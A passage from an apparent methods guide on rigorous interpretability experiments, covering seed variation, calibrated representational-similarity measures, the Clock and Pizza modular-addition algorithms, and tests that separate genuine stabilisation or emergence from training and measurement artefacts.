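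Strict scoring can create such groups. If a single wrong digit makes a long addition count as wrong, a small improvement per digit can turn failure into success. Zhao and colleagues therefore also scored networks by their loss, which changes smoothly, and the groups remained. For language models answering multiple-choice questions, a dip test rejected the hypothesis that the losses had a single peak (p < 0.001). But the training losses of 80 such models had one smooth peak, so an experimenter who looked only at training loss would have thought that all the runs had turned out alike.

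A dip test needs far more than five runs, so with few runs it is best to plot each one as its own dot. A rare outcome may still be absent from the plot. If 20% of runs fail to form clusters, a set of five will contain no failures about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

How stable training looks also depends on the measurement. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten runs of the Pythia language model at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, varying the starting weights and the data order together. Accuracy on standard tests was mostly consistent between seeds. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size and both with sudden jumps in training loss. But networks with nearly the same score often got different questions right. Agreement between seeds on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance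 and 1 is perfect.

Runs can also differ in when they learn. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, used ten seeds at each of the same five sizes to test whether the models could continue a repeated sequence of numbers. At the smaller sizes, some seeds never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten learned within a short stretch of training, but at different points. A run without clusters at step 10,000 may therefore only be late, so it is worth training it longer before counting it as a failure. Averaging the curves of several runs hides when each run changes and how suddenly. If five runs each jump from 0.45 to 0.65 at different steps, their average climbs gradually.

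When outcomes form two groups, the share of runs that succeed and the average score among those runs describe them better than a single number. Zhao and colleagues reported both for networks that learn addition, counting a run as a success if its accuracy was above 20%. Measuring the share precisely takes many runs. "Memory or a Clock?" estimates that it takes 93 seeds to detect a 10-point difference between two agents in the share of successful seeds, and 369 to detect a 5-point difference. If three of the example network's five runs form clusters, the experimenter can say with 95% confidence only that more than 19% of runs would.

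### When one run is enough

One run can show that a result is possible. If a network with 64 hidden units forms three clusters that pass the earlier checks, networks of this kind can learn such clusters. One run can also refute a universal claim. One network that succeeds at the task without the clusters shows that the task doesn't require them. Similarly, Kolen's untrained networks showed that clusters can appear without training.

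A measurement of one network is also sound if the conclusion is limited to that network. Someone who plans to use a particular trained model needs to know about that model, and other seeds matter less. For example, "In this network, unit 17 follows brightness with a correlation of 0.6 on 40 new photographs" is a complete finding, but it would be an overstatement to conclude from it that networks trained on this task have brightness units.

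### When more runs cost too much

A compromise that takes less compute is to repeat one condition and use its spread as a guide for the others. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 language models with planted habits to see how the training method affects attempts to detect those habits. They repeated one of their three families of models with three data orders to estimate the noise. This assumes that the other conditions are about equally noisy, which may be wrong. Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge making the same assumption when they apply their 7.7-point range to other models.

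Runs from different conditions can also be analyzed together. In the Greek experiments, the only accuracy effect that survived was a 6.9-point difference between training recipes. This difference is smaller than the range between seeds, but it was measured across 15 separately trained models rather than a single pair (p = 0.0008).

Resetting part of a trained network and training it further takes less compute than training a new one from scratch. Zhao and colleagues did this 80 times with language models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, each time giving the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights and then training the whole model further. The 80 copies started with everything else the original had learned, so they probably varied less than 80 full runs would have.

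Smaller networks are another imperfect substitute. In PolyPythias, the scores of probes for grammar and meaning rose in almost the same way at every network size, with correlations of 0.98 or more between sizes. But the two failed runs were both at the largest size, so the 40 smaller runs didn't show that failure. Public collections of runs can also help with planning. "Equivalence testing" uses a collection of 1,000 runs of one small image network, each from a different seed, with a checkpoint from every pass through the data. An experimenter can repeatedly draw 5 of those runs at random and see how often 5 would have given the wrong answer.

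The example network's budget of 5 runs is 50,000 training steps. If the clusters in the first run had already formed by step 2,000, the experimenter could spend the same budget on 25 new runs and stop each one there, keeping the original learning-rate schedule. If all 25 had the clusters, the experimenter could be 95% confident that more than 88% of runs would have them at step 2,000. The few runs that continued to step 10,000 would still be the only evidence of whether the clusters last that long.

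## Checking that different runs found the same structure

Two runs of the example network may have learned the same thing even if unit 17 follows brightness in the first run but not in the second. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The 64 units have 64! possible orders, or about 10⁸⁹, and training doesn't favour any of them, so comparing unit 17 between runs is meaningless.

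For the three clusters, the experimenter can avoid matching units between runs by comparing which inputs each run groups together. The adjusted Rand index measures how well the groupings from two runs agree. Comparing whole patterns of activations takes more work.

### Ways to line up two networks

One way to compare two runs is to match their units. The experimenter correlates each unit in one run with every unit in the other across the 40 inputs, then uses an assignment algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. This works if each property has its own unit in both runs. If one run has a single brightness unit and the other spreads brightness over five units, matching will miss the similarity.

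Rotation allows for such mixtures. Let X and Y be the two tables of activations, with one row per input, one column per unit, and each unit's average subtracted. The experimenter finds the orthogonal matrix Q that minimizes ‖X − YQ‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The solution is Q = VUᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY.

The experimenter can also skip the alignment and compare how each network arranges the inputs. Each network gives a list of 780 distances, one for each pair of inputs. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) ranks the distances in each list and correlates the ranks.

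Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a popular measure of this kind:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

This similarity measure is high when pairs of inputs whose activations have a large inner product in one network also have a large one in the other. It ranges from 0 to 1. Rotating a network's activations or multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change it.

Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at which inputs are close together:

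overlap = average over inputs i of (number of inputs among the k nearest to i in both networks) / k

Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores the distances themselves. If training stretched the gaps between groups without changing any input's nearest neighbours, the overlap would stay the same but CKA could fall.

### How similar two unrelated networks look

All of these measures except RSA give positive scores on average for networks with nothing in common. To see how large the scores can be, suppose both networks' activations are independent Gaussian noise.

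For CKA, each of the 64 × 64 entries in XᵀY averages zero, but its square averages 39. The squares can't cancel out, so the numerator is about 39 × 64². The denominator is about 39 × 64 × (40 + 64). Dividing gives

chance CKA ≈ d / (n + d) = 64/104 ≈ 0.62

for d units and n inputs. For neighbour overlap, each of the 5 nearest inputs in one network has a 5 in 39 chance of being among the 5 nearest in the other, so the chance level is k/(n − 1) = 0.13.

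The table shows typical scores for two unrelated 64-unit networks.

| Measure | 40 inputs | 400 inputs | 4,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A unit's best correlation with any unit in the other network, ignoring sign | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Correlation between all coordinates after the best rotation | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Linear CKA | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Overlap of the 5 nearest neighbours | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.001 |

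With only 40 inputs, a rotation in 64 dimensions has enough freedom to nearly align two sets of random activations. The highest correlation among the 4,096 pairs of units in two such random sets would typically be about 0.56.

Real similarity is also hard to detect from these scores. If the true CKA, measured on unlimited inputs, were 0.25, the score on 40 inputs would average about 0.71, not far above the 0.62 for unrelated networks.

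Real activations usually vary along fewer directions than noise does, which lowers the chance level. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average CKA after shuffling the inputs of one network:

chance CKA = √(PR₁ × PR₂) / (n − 1)

PR is the participation ratio, a measure of how many dimensions the activations effectively use. It is the total variance squared, divided by the sum of the squared variances along the principal components. For the Gaussian noise on 40 inputs, PR is about 24, which again gives a chance level of 0.62. If both networks use only about 5 dimensions, the chance level is 5/39, or 0.13.

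### Removing the chance similarity

Using more inputs helps all four measures if the inputs aren't variants of the same few templates. But adding inputs changes what neighbour overlap with a fixed k measures, because the 5 nearest of 4,000 inputs are much closer than the 5 nearest of 40. In an experiment by Shi and colleagues, the median overlap of 10 neighbours between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 inputs to 0.0085 with 16,384. The overlap between language models that differed only in their seed hardly changed. Increasing k in proportion to the number of inputs keeps the scores comparable.

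Most of the chance similarity in CKA comes from each input's inner product with itself, which is positive in every network. A debiased version leaves those terms out and corrects for the effect of subtracting averages. Under shuffling, its score averages exactly 0, with a standard deviation of √(2/(n(n − 3))) for n inputs. With 40 inputs the standard deviation is 0.037, so a score of 0.25 would stand out clearly.

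A permutation test works for any of the measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, turn it into a calibrated score:

1. Compute the similarity s of the two networks on the same inputs.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in one network, so that its activations for one photograph are paired with the other network's activations for another, and recompute the similarity. Do this at least 200 times.
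3. Sort all the scores, including s, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold τ.
4. Report (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ, along with the p-value.

Two noise-like networks with a raw CKA of 0.71 would have a threshold of about 0.64, so their calibrated score would be (0.71 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64), or about 0.19. This is lower than the true similarity of 0.25 because the calibrated scale sets zero at the top of the chance range instead of its middle.

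Researchers often compare every layer of one deep network with every layer of another and report the best match. Gröger and colleagues simulated this with layers of pure noise and found that the best CKA score rose with the number of layers. Calibrating each pair of layers before picking the best didn't fully solve the problem. They solved it by repeatedly shuffling the order of the inputs in one network, using the same shuffle for all its layers each time, and setting the threshold from the best scores those shuffles produced.

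### Do large models converge?

These corrections have changed the evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as models grow more capable, even image models and text models come to represent the world in the same way.

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model on 1,024 captioned images. Before calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability was 0.86. Calibration reduced it to 0.45. For the overlap of 10 neighbours, the correlation changed only from 0.85 to 0.84. All 204 pairs remained more similar than chance by both kinds of measure, but calibration weakened the evidence that overall geometry becomes more alike as models improve. They concluded that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them. They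 attributed the earlier trend to larger models being wider, which raises chance similarity, and deeper, which gives more layers to choose from.

In a follow-up released in October 2026, Shi and colleagues dispute the role of width. They reduced every model's activations to 128 principal components, so that all had the same width. In the BLOOMZ family of language models, the correlation between CKA and model size stayed the same in the middle layer and fell only from 0.92 to 0.85 in the last. The test covered one family, at layers chosen in advance.

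The researchers suggest that calibrating the best match can itself remove a real trend. The threshold depends mostly on the pair of layers with the highest chance similarity, which may not be the pair with the best match. In BLOOMZ, the highest chance levels were mostly in the first two layers, while most of the best matches were near the end. Calibrating the best match changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family. In the Pythia family it changed only from 0.93 to 0.89, although the researchers had predicted a clear drop. When the layers were fixed in advance, the calibrated trend stayed positive in all four families tested.

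The LLaMA-1 and BLOOMZ results don't establish that the overall geometry converges. The LLaMA-1 result rests on only three model sizes, and normalising the activations differently reversed the BLOOMZ trend in the middle layer, from 0.70 to −1.00. Shi and colleagues leave the question open.

The runs of the example network all have the same width and a single hidden layer, but their effective dimension can differ. Three tight clusters of equal size lie at the corners of a triangle, so they span only two dimensions. The chance CKA between two runs with such clusters is 2/39, or about 0.05, while between two untrained networks that use 10 dimensions it is about 0.26. Chance therefore raises the raw scores of the untrained networks more, so the debiased version is the better choice here.

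### Agreement that training didn't produce

A score above the shuffled scores shows that two networks respond to the same inputs in related ways. Two untrained networks may also do this, since both are likely to keep dark photographs apart from bright ones. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a case where two random networks had a higher RSA score than two networks trained on the same task.

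Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, made two scrambled copies of an image network by adding strong random noise to every weight. In the first layer, the two copies had a CKA of 0.99, while the original network and a version of it trained further on a similar task had only 0.95. The comparison used just 20 images, which inflates all such scores, but the small sample alone doesn't explain why the scrambled pair scored higher.

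To correct for this, they measured how similar the raw images were to one another and used regression to subtract that pattern from each network's table of similarities:

corrected K = K − α × K₀

K holds the inner products between the network's representations of the inputs, K₀ holds those between the raw inputs, and α is the regression coefficient. With the correction, the trained pair now scores higher than the scrambled pair, as expected (0.72 versus 0.43), but 0.43 is still far from zero. The correction assumes that the inputs have a linear effect, and it doesn't remove the shared architecture's contribution.

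Measuring how well untrained networks agree is therefore safer. Cui and colleagues did this in a larger test, using 50 randomised networks to check whether pairs of networks trained on two different sets of photographs were more similar than the randomised ones. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of the trained pairs as more similar, depending on the method of randomisation, while the corrected version identified all of them. In the last four blocks, neither version identified more than 4%. The training sets were different, so the later layers may really have had little in common.

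For the example network, suppose the five trained runs have an average pairwise debiased CKA of 0.70 and untrained networks average 0.55 (invented numbers), so training increases agreement by 0.15. Five runs make 10 pairs, but these aren't 10 independent results, because each run appears in four of them. To account for this, the experimenter can create 95 untrained networks, divide them into 19 sets of five and compute the average similarity within each set. If the trained set scores higher than all 19, p = 1/20 = 0.05.

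Training can also reduce agreement. If the trained runs agree less than the untrained ones, they may each have learned something different. Gröger and colleagues found a calibrated CKA of zero between unrelated random networks given the same inputs, but those inputs were Gaussian noise, which has no groups for the networks to preserve.

### Equal accuracy, different algorithms

Runs that perform equally well can work differently. The best-studied example is modular addition, where the sum returns to zero when it reaches a fixed number, like hours on a clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59. Many of the networks that reached 100% accuracy placed the 59 numbers around circles in their embeddings, but they used those circles in at least two ways.

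One method is the Clock, which earlier work found by decoding a single network. It adds the angles of the two numbers to get the angle of the answer. This requires multiplying the inputs together. A transformer can do that with attention, which controls how much each part of the input contributes.

The other method, the Pizza, takes the midpoint between the two numbers and finds which slice of the circle it falls in. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 is in the direction of 2, as is the midpoint of 12 and 4, and both pairs add up to 4. The pair 7 and 9 also adds up to 4 on a clock, but its midpoint is in the direction of 8, opposite 2. Each answer therefore has two opposite slices. The network can find the right pair of slices using absolute values, which are easy to compute with ReLU units.

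The Pizza has a weakness that makes it possible to detect. If two numbers are opposite each other, their midpoint is at the centre of the circle, where all the slices meet. The network's score for the correct answer should therefore depend on the difference between the two numbers:

Clock score for answer c = cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza score for answer c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w sets the spacing around the circle. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the score for the correct answer varied among pairs with the same difference, as a fraction of its variation among all pairs. The fraction was 0.17 in a network without working attention and 0.85 in one with it. When they kept one circle at a time in the first network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its outputs, and the Clock formula explained 75%. Both networks had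 perfect accuracy and similar circles, so neither test scores nor a plot of the embeddings would have distinguished them.

These two networks differed in architecture. Across many runs, networks with stronger attention were more likely to learn the Clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to learn it. Only 34% of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy had circular embeddings. The others had lines or more complicated curves, which the researchers didn't fully analyse. These runs varied in width and attention as well as in their random starting weights, so we can't tell from the 34% how often changing the seed alone produces a different algorithm.

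In 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda reported a different kind of variation in networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups, a class of tasks that includes modular addition. The networks all learned circuits from one family, but which of those circuits a run learned, and in what order, was arbitrary.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) questions whether the Clock and the Pizza are really two algorithms, arguing that both are versions of an approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem lets you identify a number from its remainders. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 2 when divided by 4. In the Pizza network from the 2023 study, one group of units goes around the circle 15 times over the 59 numbers, or once every 3.93 numbers, so a unit that responds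 strongly to some number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. That group alone leaves several candidates for the answer, but other groups have different spacings, and together they single out one. The 2025 paper found the same pattern in a Clock network.

Both descriptions can be right, because the networks combine partial answers in the same way but compute each partial answer differently. Whether two runs "found the same structure" depends on which level the claim is about, so the experimenter should specify the level before comparing the runs.

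Similarity scores can't settle whether two runs work in the same way. If one run arranges the 59 numbers in a circle that goes around 3 times and another uses a circle that goes around 17 times, the CKA between their embeddings is exactly 0, even if both runs use the Clock. This is because cosine waves with different whole numbers of cycles are uncorrelated. If a Clock network and a Pizza network both use the circle that goes around 3 times, the CKA is 1. An experimenter can start by comparing the two runs' outputs input by input, since the Pizza was identified from its outputs' dependence on a − b.

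## Testing whether activations have stabilised

The three clusters in the example network's first run hardly moved late in training, so they seem to have stabilised.

Activations can stabilise in two senses, and both can happen without any learned structure. During training, the activations for a fixed set of inputs may change less and less from one checkpoint to the next. In a recurrent network with frozen weights, the activations may stop changing as the network processes the same input at every step.

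### A falling learning rate stops everything

In plain gradient descent, each step changes the weights by the gradient (the slope of the error) multiplied by the learning rate. If the rate falls to zero, the weights stop changing, and so do the activations.

A common schedule lowers the learning rate along half a cosine wave. In a run of 10,000 steps, the first 1,000 account for about 20% of the learning rate summed over the run, and the last 1,000 account for 0.16%. If the gradients stayed the same size, the weights would move about 100 times less in the last 1,000 steps than in the first 1,000.

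*Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) measured how much the weights varied over 20 consecutive checkpoints late in training. When the learning rate followed a cosine decay and was then held at one millionth, the variance was 0.01% of its value under a constant learning rate. Averaging also reduced the variance. Under the constant rate, a running average of the weights had 0.08% of the variance of the weights themselves.

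Rounding can stop a network's weights from changing before the learning rate reaches zero. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that the overall size of a language model's weights stopped changing during training once the learning rate fell below 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, and suggests that limited numerical precision may have been the cause. Weights can also stop changing while the learning rate is constant. Once a classifier fits all its training examples confidently, the gradients become tiny, even if the labels are random and the network has only memorised them.

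A network can still be making progress while its loss curve is flat. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares the loss to a steep valley with a river at the bottom. At a high learning rate, the weights bounce between the hillsides, which hides their slow progress downstream. When the rate drops, the bouncing dies down and the loss falls sharply. The valley is a conjecture, but there is some evidence for it. Along a straight line between the weights of two checkpoints from the constant-rate phase, the loss dips in the middle, while between two from the decay phase it falls steadily. During the training of *Daedalus-150M* (2026), a small language model, an observer mistook such a plateau, lasting from about step 20,000 to step 68,461, for a stall.

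### A steady random walk looks calmer with time

Suppose the learning rate is constant and training only moves the weights at random, in steps of length 1. In a space with many dimensions, the steps are nearly perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up and the distance from the start after t steps is about √t. The positions at steps t and t + s share their first t steps, so their inner product is about t. Measured from the start, the cosine between them is

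t / (√t × √(t + s)) = √(t / (t + s))

The cosine similarity between a random walk's positions at steps 1,000 and 1,100 is 0.95, and between its positions at steps 9,000 and 9,100 it is 0.995. The walk moves the same distance in both intervals, about 10 step lengths. The later cosine is higher only because the walk is by then further from its start.

Comparing every checkpoint with the last one is even more misleading. For a random walk of 10,000 steps, the cosine with the final position is 0.50 at step 2,500, 0.71 at step 5,000 and 0.95 at step 9,000. The cosine reaches 1 at whatever step the experimenter stops, so its rise is not evidence that a network is approaching a final state.

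Measuring the plain distance moved over a fixed number of steps is safer. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) compared this distance with a random walk for the weights of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model trained on code at a constant learning rate. With the Adam optimiser, each step moves a weight by about the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient, so D independent steps would move it by about η√D. For the example network with η = 0.001, that is 0.032 per weight over 1,000 steps. If weights move much further than this, they have been moving in a consistent direction. If they move much less, later steps have partly reversed earlier ones. In the one layer Wilam measured, the weights moved 0.65 of the random-walk distance over 20,000–30,000 steps early in training and 0.30 late in training. The constant learning rate can't explain this slowdown.

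Another test is to measure how quickly the distance grows. In a random walk, the squared distance from any checkpoint is proportional to the number of steps since then. If it grows faster, the movement has a direction, and if it grows more slowly, something is confining it. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) found faster growth early in training and slower growth later. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD* (2021), Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues resumed training five image networks whose performance had converged. The size of each step stayed nearly constant, and the networks kept moving further from where they had been.

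### What principal components do to a random walk

Experimenters often plot the path of training. At each checkpoint, the example network's 64 activations for each of 40 inputs make a list of 2,560 numbers. The experimenter plots the checkpoints along the first two principal components of the lists from all checkpoints.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what a random walk looks like in such a plot. The result depends only on the inner products between checkpoints. When there are many more dimensions than checkpoints, those inner products simply count the steps that two checkpoints share, so they are nearly the same for every random walk. Checkpoints close in time share most of their steps, and the patterns that capture most of the variance are therefore slow waves. For a walk of n steps, the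 k-th component follows

cos(πkt / n), with a share 6 / (π²k²) of the variance

The first component accounts for about 61% of the variance, the second for 15% and the third for 7%. An experimenter could easily mistake the 61% for evidence that training follows one main direction. Plotting the second component against the first gives a smooth arc, because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1 is a parabola in cos θ. All 5 seeds would show the same arc, apart from an arbitrary flip, even if every run were pure noise.

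The first component of the walk seems to settle, even though the walk itself never slowed down. The component follows half a cosine wave, which is flat at both ends, so the last 1,000 of 10,000 steps cover only 2.4% of its range, compared with 16% for the middle 1,000.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied a noisy walk in a bowl, where each step includes a pull towards the bottom:

new position = (1 − α) × old position + random step

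The pull shrinks the squared distance r² from the bottom to (1 − α)²r², and a random step of length 1 adds about 1 to it. The two balance when

r = 1 / √(α(2 − α))

With α = 0.01, the distance levels off at about 7 step lengths. In thousands of dimensions, nearly all random steps lead sideways, so the walk wanders around a sphere and almost never passes near the bottom, though it often would in two dimensions. After 300 steps, the cosine between its old and new positions, measured from the bottom, is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, but a plot of distance from the bottom, or of the loss, would be flat over those steps.

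Midway through the training of ResNet-50, a large image network, the paths looked almost identical to those of random walks, except that the first component explained more of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compare them to a random walk with a steady drift. We would therefore expect a smooth arc whether a network is learning or just changing at random.

### Checking a bend in the path

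Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained small transformers to predict a number from earlier examples in a sequence. Each sequence followed a linear rule drawn from a set that was fixed for each model. A model could memorise the set or use ridge regression, a general method that also works for new rules. With a moderate number of rules, the path of the model's predictions in a principal component plot bent towards ridge regression before turning towards the memorised solution.

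The researchers acknowledge that a random walk would also produce a turn. They treated this one as meaningful only because a separate measurement agreed with it. The error on sequences with new rules fell until around the time of the turn, then rose. With 128 rules, the minimum came at step 14,700, when the learning rate was still rising, so learning-rate decay can't have caused the turn. After fitting the components, they also added the predictions of the two ideal solutions to the plot, which showed what the path was approaching.

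The choice of checkpoints affects such plots too. Carroll and colleagues combined evenly spaced checkpoints with others concentrated early in training, and the components looked fairly different without the additional early checkpoints. In *Mode Dynamics* (2026), changing the number of checkpoints also changed the individual components of a training path, but hardly changed how many components mattered. An experimenter can repeat the analysis with only every second checkpoint, and then only every fifth, to see whether a bend remains.

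### Steady behaviour, changing units

A network's behaviour can settle while its units keep changing, which neuroscientists call representational drift. Wilam looked for it in OpenCoder using 169 pieces of Python grammar, such as the keyword "for". For each piece, he tracked the 5% of neurons that responded to it most. For the 16 pieces whose loss could be measured directly, the loss levelled off within the first 4% of training. The set of neurons never settled for any of the 169 pieces. Near the end of training, about 30% of the set still changed over 20,000–30,000 steps, in addition to the 16% that changed when he drew new prompts.

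Failing to find settling means little if the test couldn't have detected it. Wilam therefore added artificial settling to the real measurements. The test detected an abrupt stop in 99% of cases but missed gradual settling that began in the second half of training. In a separate branch of training where the learning rate decayed, the neurons changed more slowly for all 169 pieces. But the training data changed at the same moment, so either change could have caused the slowdown.

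*Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) explains how drift can arise. Many settings of the weights can give the same minimal loss. If noise in the gradients pushes the weights away from these settings, training pulls them back. If it moves the weights from one of these settings to another, the loss doesn't change, so training doesn't correct the move and the weights wander. The theory covers a simple linear network, and Wilam does not settle what causes the drift in OpenCoder.

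Anyone claiming that activations have stabilised therefore has to specify whether they mean the behaviour, the distances between inputs or the individual units. In the example network, the three clusters could stay in place while unit 17 stopped following brightness and another unit started following it.

A pattern can also persist without being useful. Biderman and colleagues give the example of selective neurons, which respond to only one class of input. These neurons turned out to harm performance, although researchers had hoped they would help explain how networks work. Later work traced them to an early stage of training.

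### Settling over recurrent steps

In a recurrent network with frozen weights and a constant input, the activations at each step depend on those before:

h(t + 1) = tanh(W h(t) + u)

Here h is the vector of 64 activations, W is the matrix of recurrent weights, and u is the input's contribution. The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 and never moves two numbers further apart. The largest singular value of W, written σ, is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. Each step therefore multiplies the distance between two states by at most σ.

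If σ is below 1, all starting states converge on a single fixed point. Two states of 64 units can start at most 2√64 = 16 apart, so with σ = 0.9 they are less than 0.0005 apart after 100 steps. This can happen without any training, because weights drawn at random from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05 give a σ of about 0.8.

The resting states can form meaningful clusters too. For two inputs that contribute u and u′, the fixed points h\* and h′\* satisfy

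‖h\* − h′\*‖ ≤ ‖u − u′‖ / (1 − σ)

because the recurrent weights contribute at most σ times the distance between the fixed points, and the inputs contribute the rest. Similar photographs therefore come to rest near each other. This is the contraction behind Kolen's clusters, with one input held constant instead of a sequence.

A network with σ above 1 can still settle, because a strong input can push its units to the flat ends of tanh, where they barely respond to one another. Random networks with large weights may also have several resting states, cycle or never settle.

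Some networks seem to settle only because they update slowly. If each step moves the activations h 1% of the way to their new values, they will hardly change per step even when they are far from a fixed point. The distance between h and tanh(Wh + u) is a better measure, because it is zero only at a fixed point.

To look for an effect of training, the experimenter can start the trained network and untrained copies of it from 100 random states for each input and count the different resting states each network reaches. If the trained network has two resting states for a photograph and 20 untrained copies have one each for the same photograph, training has changed the dynamics, but perhaps only by making the weights larger. A stricter control keeps the singular values of the trained weight matrix W and replaces its singular vectors with random ones. This preserves how much W can stretch a vector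 but removes the directions it learned.

### Jumps that come from the measure

Experimenters also report structure that appears suddenly rather than settling slowly. Suppose the example network's cluster score rises evenly from 0.50 to 0.62 over 10,000 steps, and the experimenter counts clusters as present once the score passes 0.58, the highest score of any untrained network. The clusters will then "appear" at about step 6,700, although the score rises no faster there than at any other step. Any method that reports a whole number of clusters can create a jump in the same way.

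This problem is central to a dispute about large language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the reported jumps came from how answers were scored. If a model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets a five-digit answer entirely right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the score goes from 3% to 17% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls evenly from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5.

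Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model with a true score of 3% will get zero on a 20-question test about half the time. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models more arithmetic problems, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent were measured with one of two all-or-nothing scores. Schaeffer and colleagues also created a jump of their own by training small networks to reproduce images and counting only the images with an error below a cutoff. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger, but the count rose abruptly.

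They don't claim that every jump is a mirage, and later studies suggest that some are real. A reply quoted in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) reports that some abilities appear once a model's training loss falls below a certain level, whether or not the score is continuous. Zhao and colleagues' runs fell into two groups even when scored by loss. They also found that the share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks got larger, although the results from a single run at each size could jump from failure to success.

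Continuous measures can also hide a jump, because averaging over examples smooths out sudden changes just as averaging over runs does. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples by how their losses changed during training. The groups corresponded to digit positions. When the researchers also separated the loss changes by direction in weight space, they found groups that corresponded to carrying a digit.

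To locate the start of a breakthrough in a curve f, they choose the step t that maximises

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where Δ is a fixed number of steps. This finds where the curve speeds up most. But every curve has such a step, including one made of noise, so an experimenter should check that the acceleration is larger than in control runs.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same point in training, and takes this as evidence of a real reorganisation. Such agreement is more convincing than a jump in one thresholded score, but it is weaker if all the measures come from one run, because a single unusual batch of data could disturb them all.

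Smoothing and the choice of axis can make sudden changes look gradual or gradual changes look sudden. A moving average over 10 checkpoints spreads a sudden jump over all 10. It also turns independent noise into gentle waves, because neighbouring averages share 9 of their 10 values. A logarithmic time axis can make steady change look sudden. On an axis from step 1 to step 10,000, the second half of training occupies the last 7.5% of the width, so an even rise seems to shoot up at the end. A quick plot of the raw values on a linear axis avoids these distortions.

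### Tests that can tell stabilisation from freezing

To test whether the clusters stopped moving only because the learning rate decayed, the experimenter can start by training two copies of the network from a checkpoint before most of the decay, say step 5,000. Both copies see the same data in the same order, but one follows the original schedule and the other keeps the learning rate constant. If the clusters stop moving only in the copy with the original schedule, the decay explains why they stopped. The constant-rate copy will be noisier, so the experimenter should compare how far the clusters move over a fixed gap of, say, 1,000 steps.

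Training the constant-rate copy to at least step 20,000 then shows whether the clusters last. Networks learning modular addition can spend thousands of steps at perfect training accuracy before suddenly beginning to generalise, so activations that have barely changed for a while may still change later.

A third test is to disturb the network and see whether the pattern returns. The experimenter copies the network, adds random noise to one copy's weights, and continues training both. The noise is about as large as the distance the weights normally move in 1,000 steps. In a hypothetical run, the adjusted Rand index between the two copies' clusters falls to 0.4. If it then recovers to 0.9, training is maintaining the grouping. If it stays at 0.4, either training was not maintaining the clusters or the learning rate was too low to restore them. Individual units may not recover even when the clusters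 do, because training does not necessarily undo drift that leaves the loss unchanged.

Using different starting points disturbs training more. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, distinguishes stability at the end of training from stabilisation. Runs that share a starting point may agree at the end because they never moved far apart. Runs that start far apart and move closer together are better evidence that the data shape the result.

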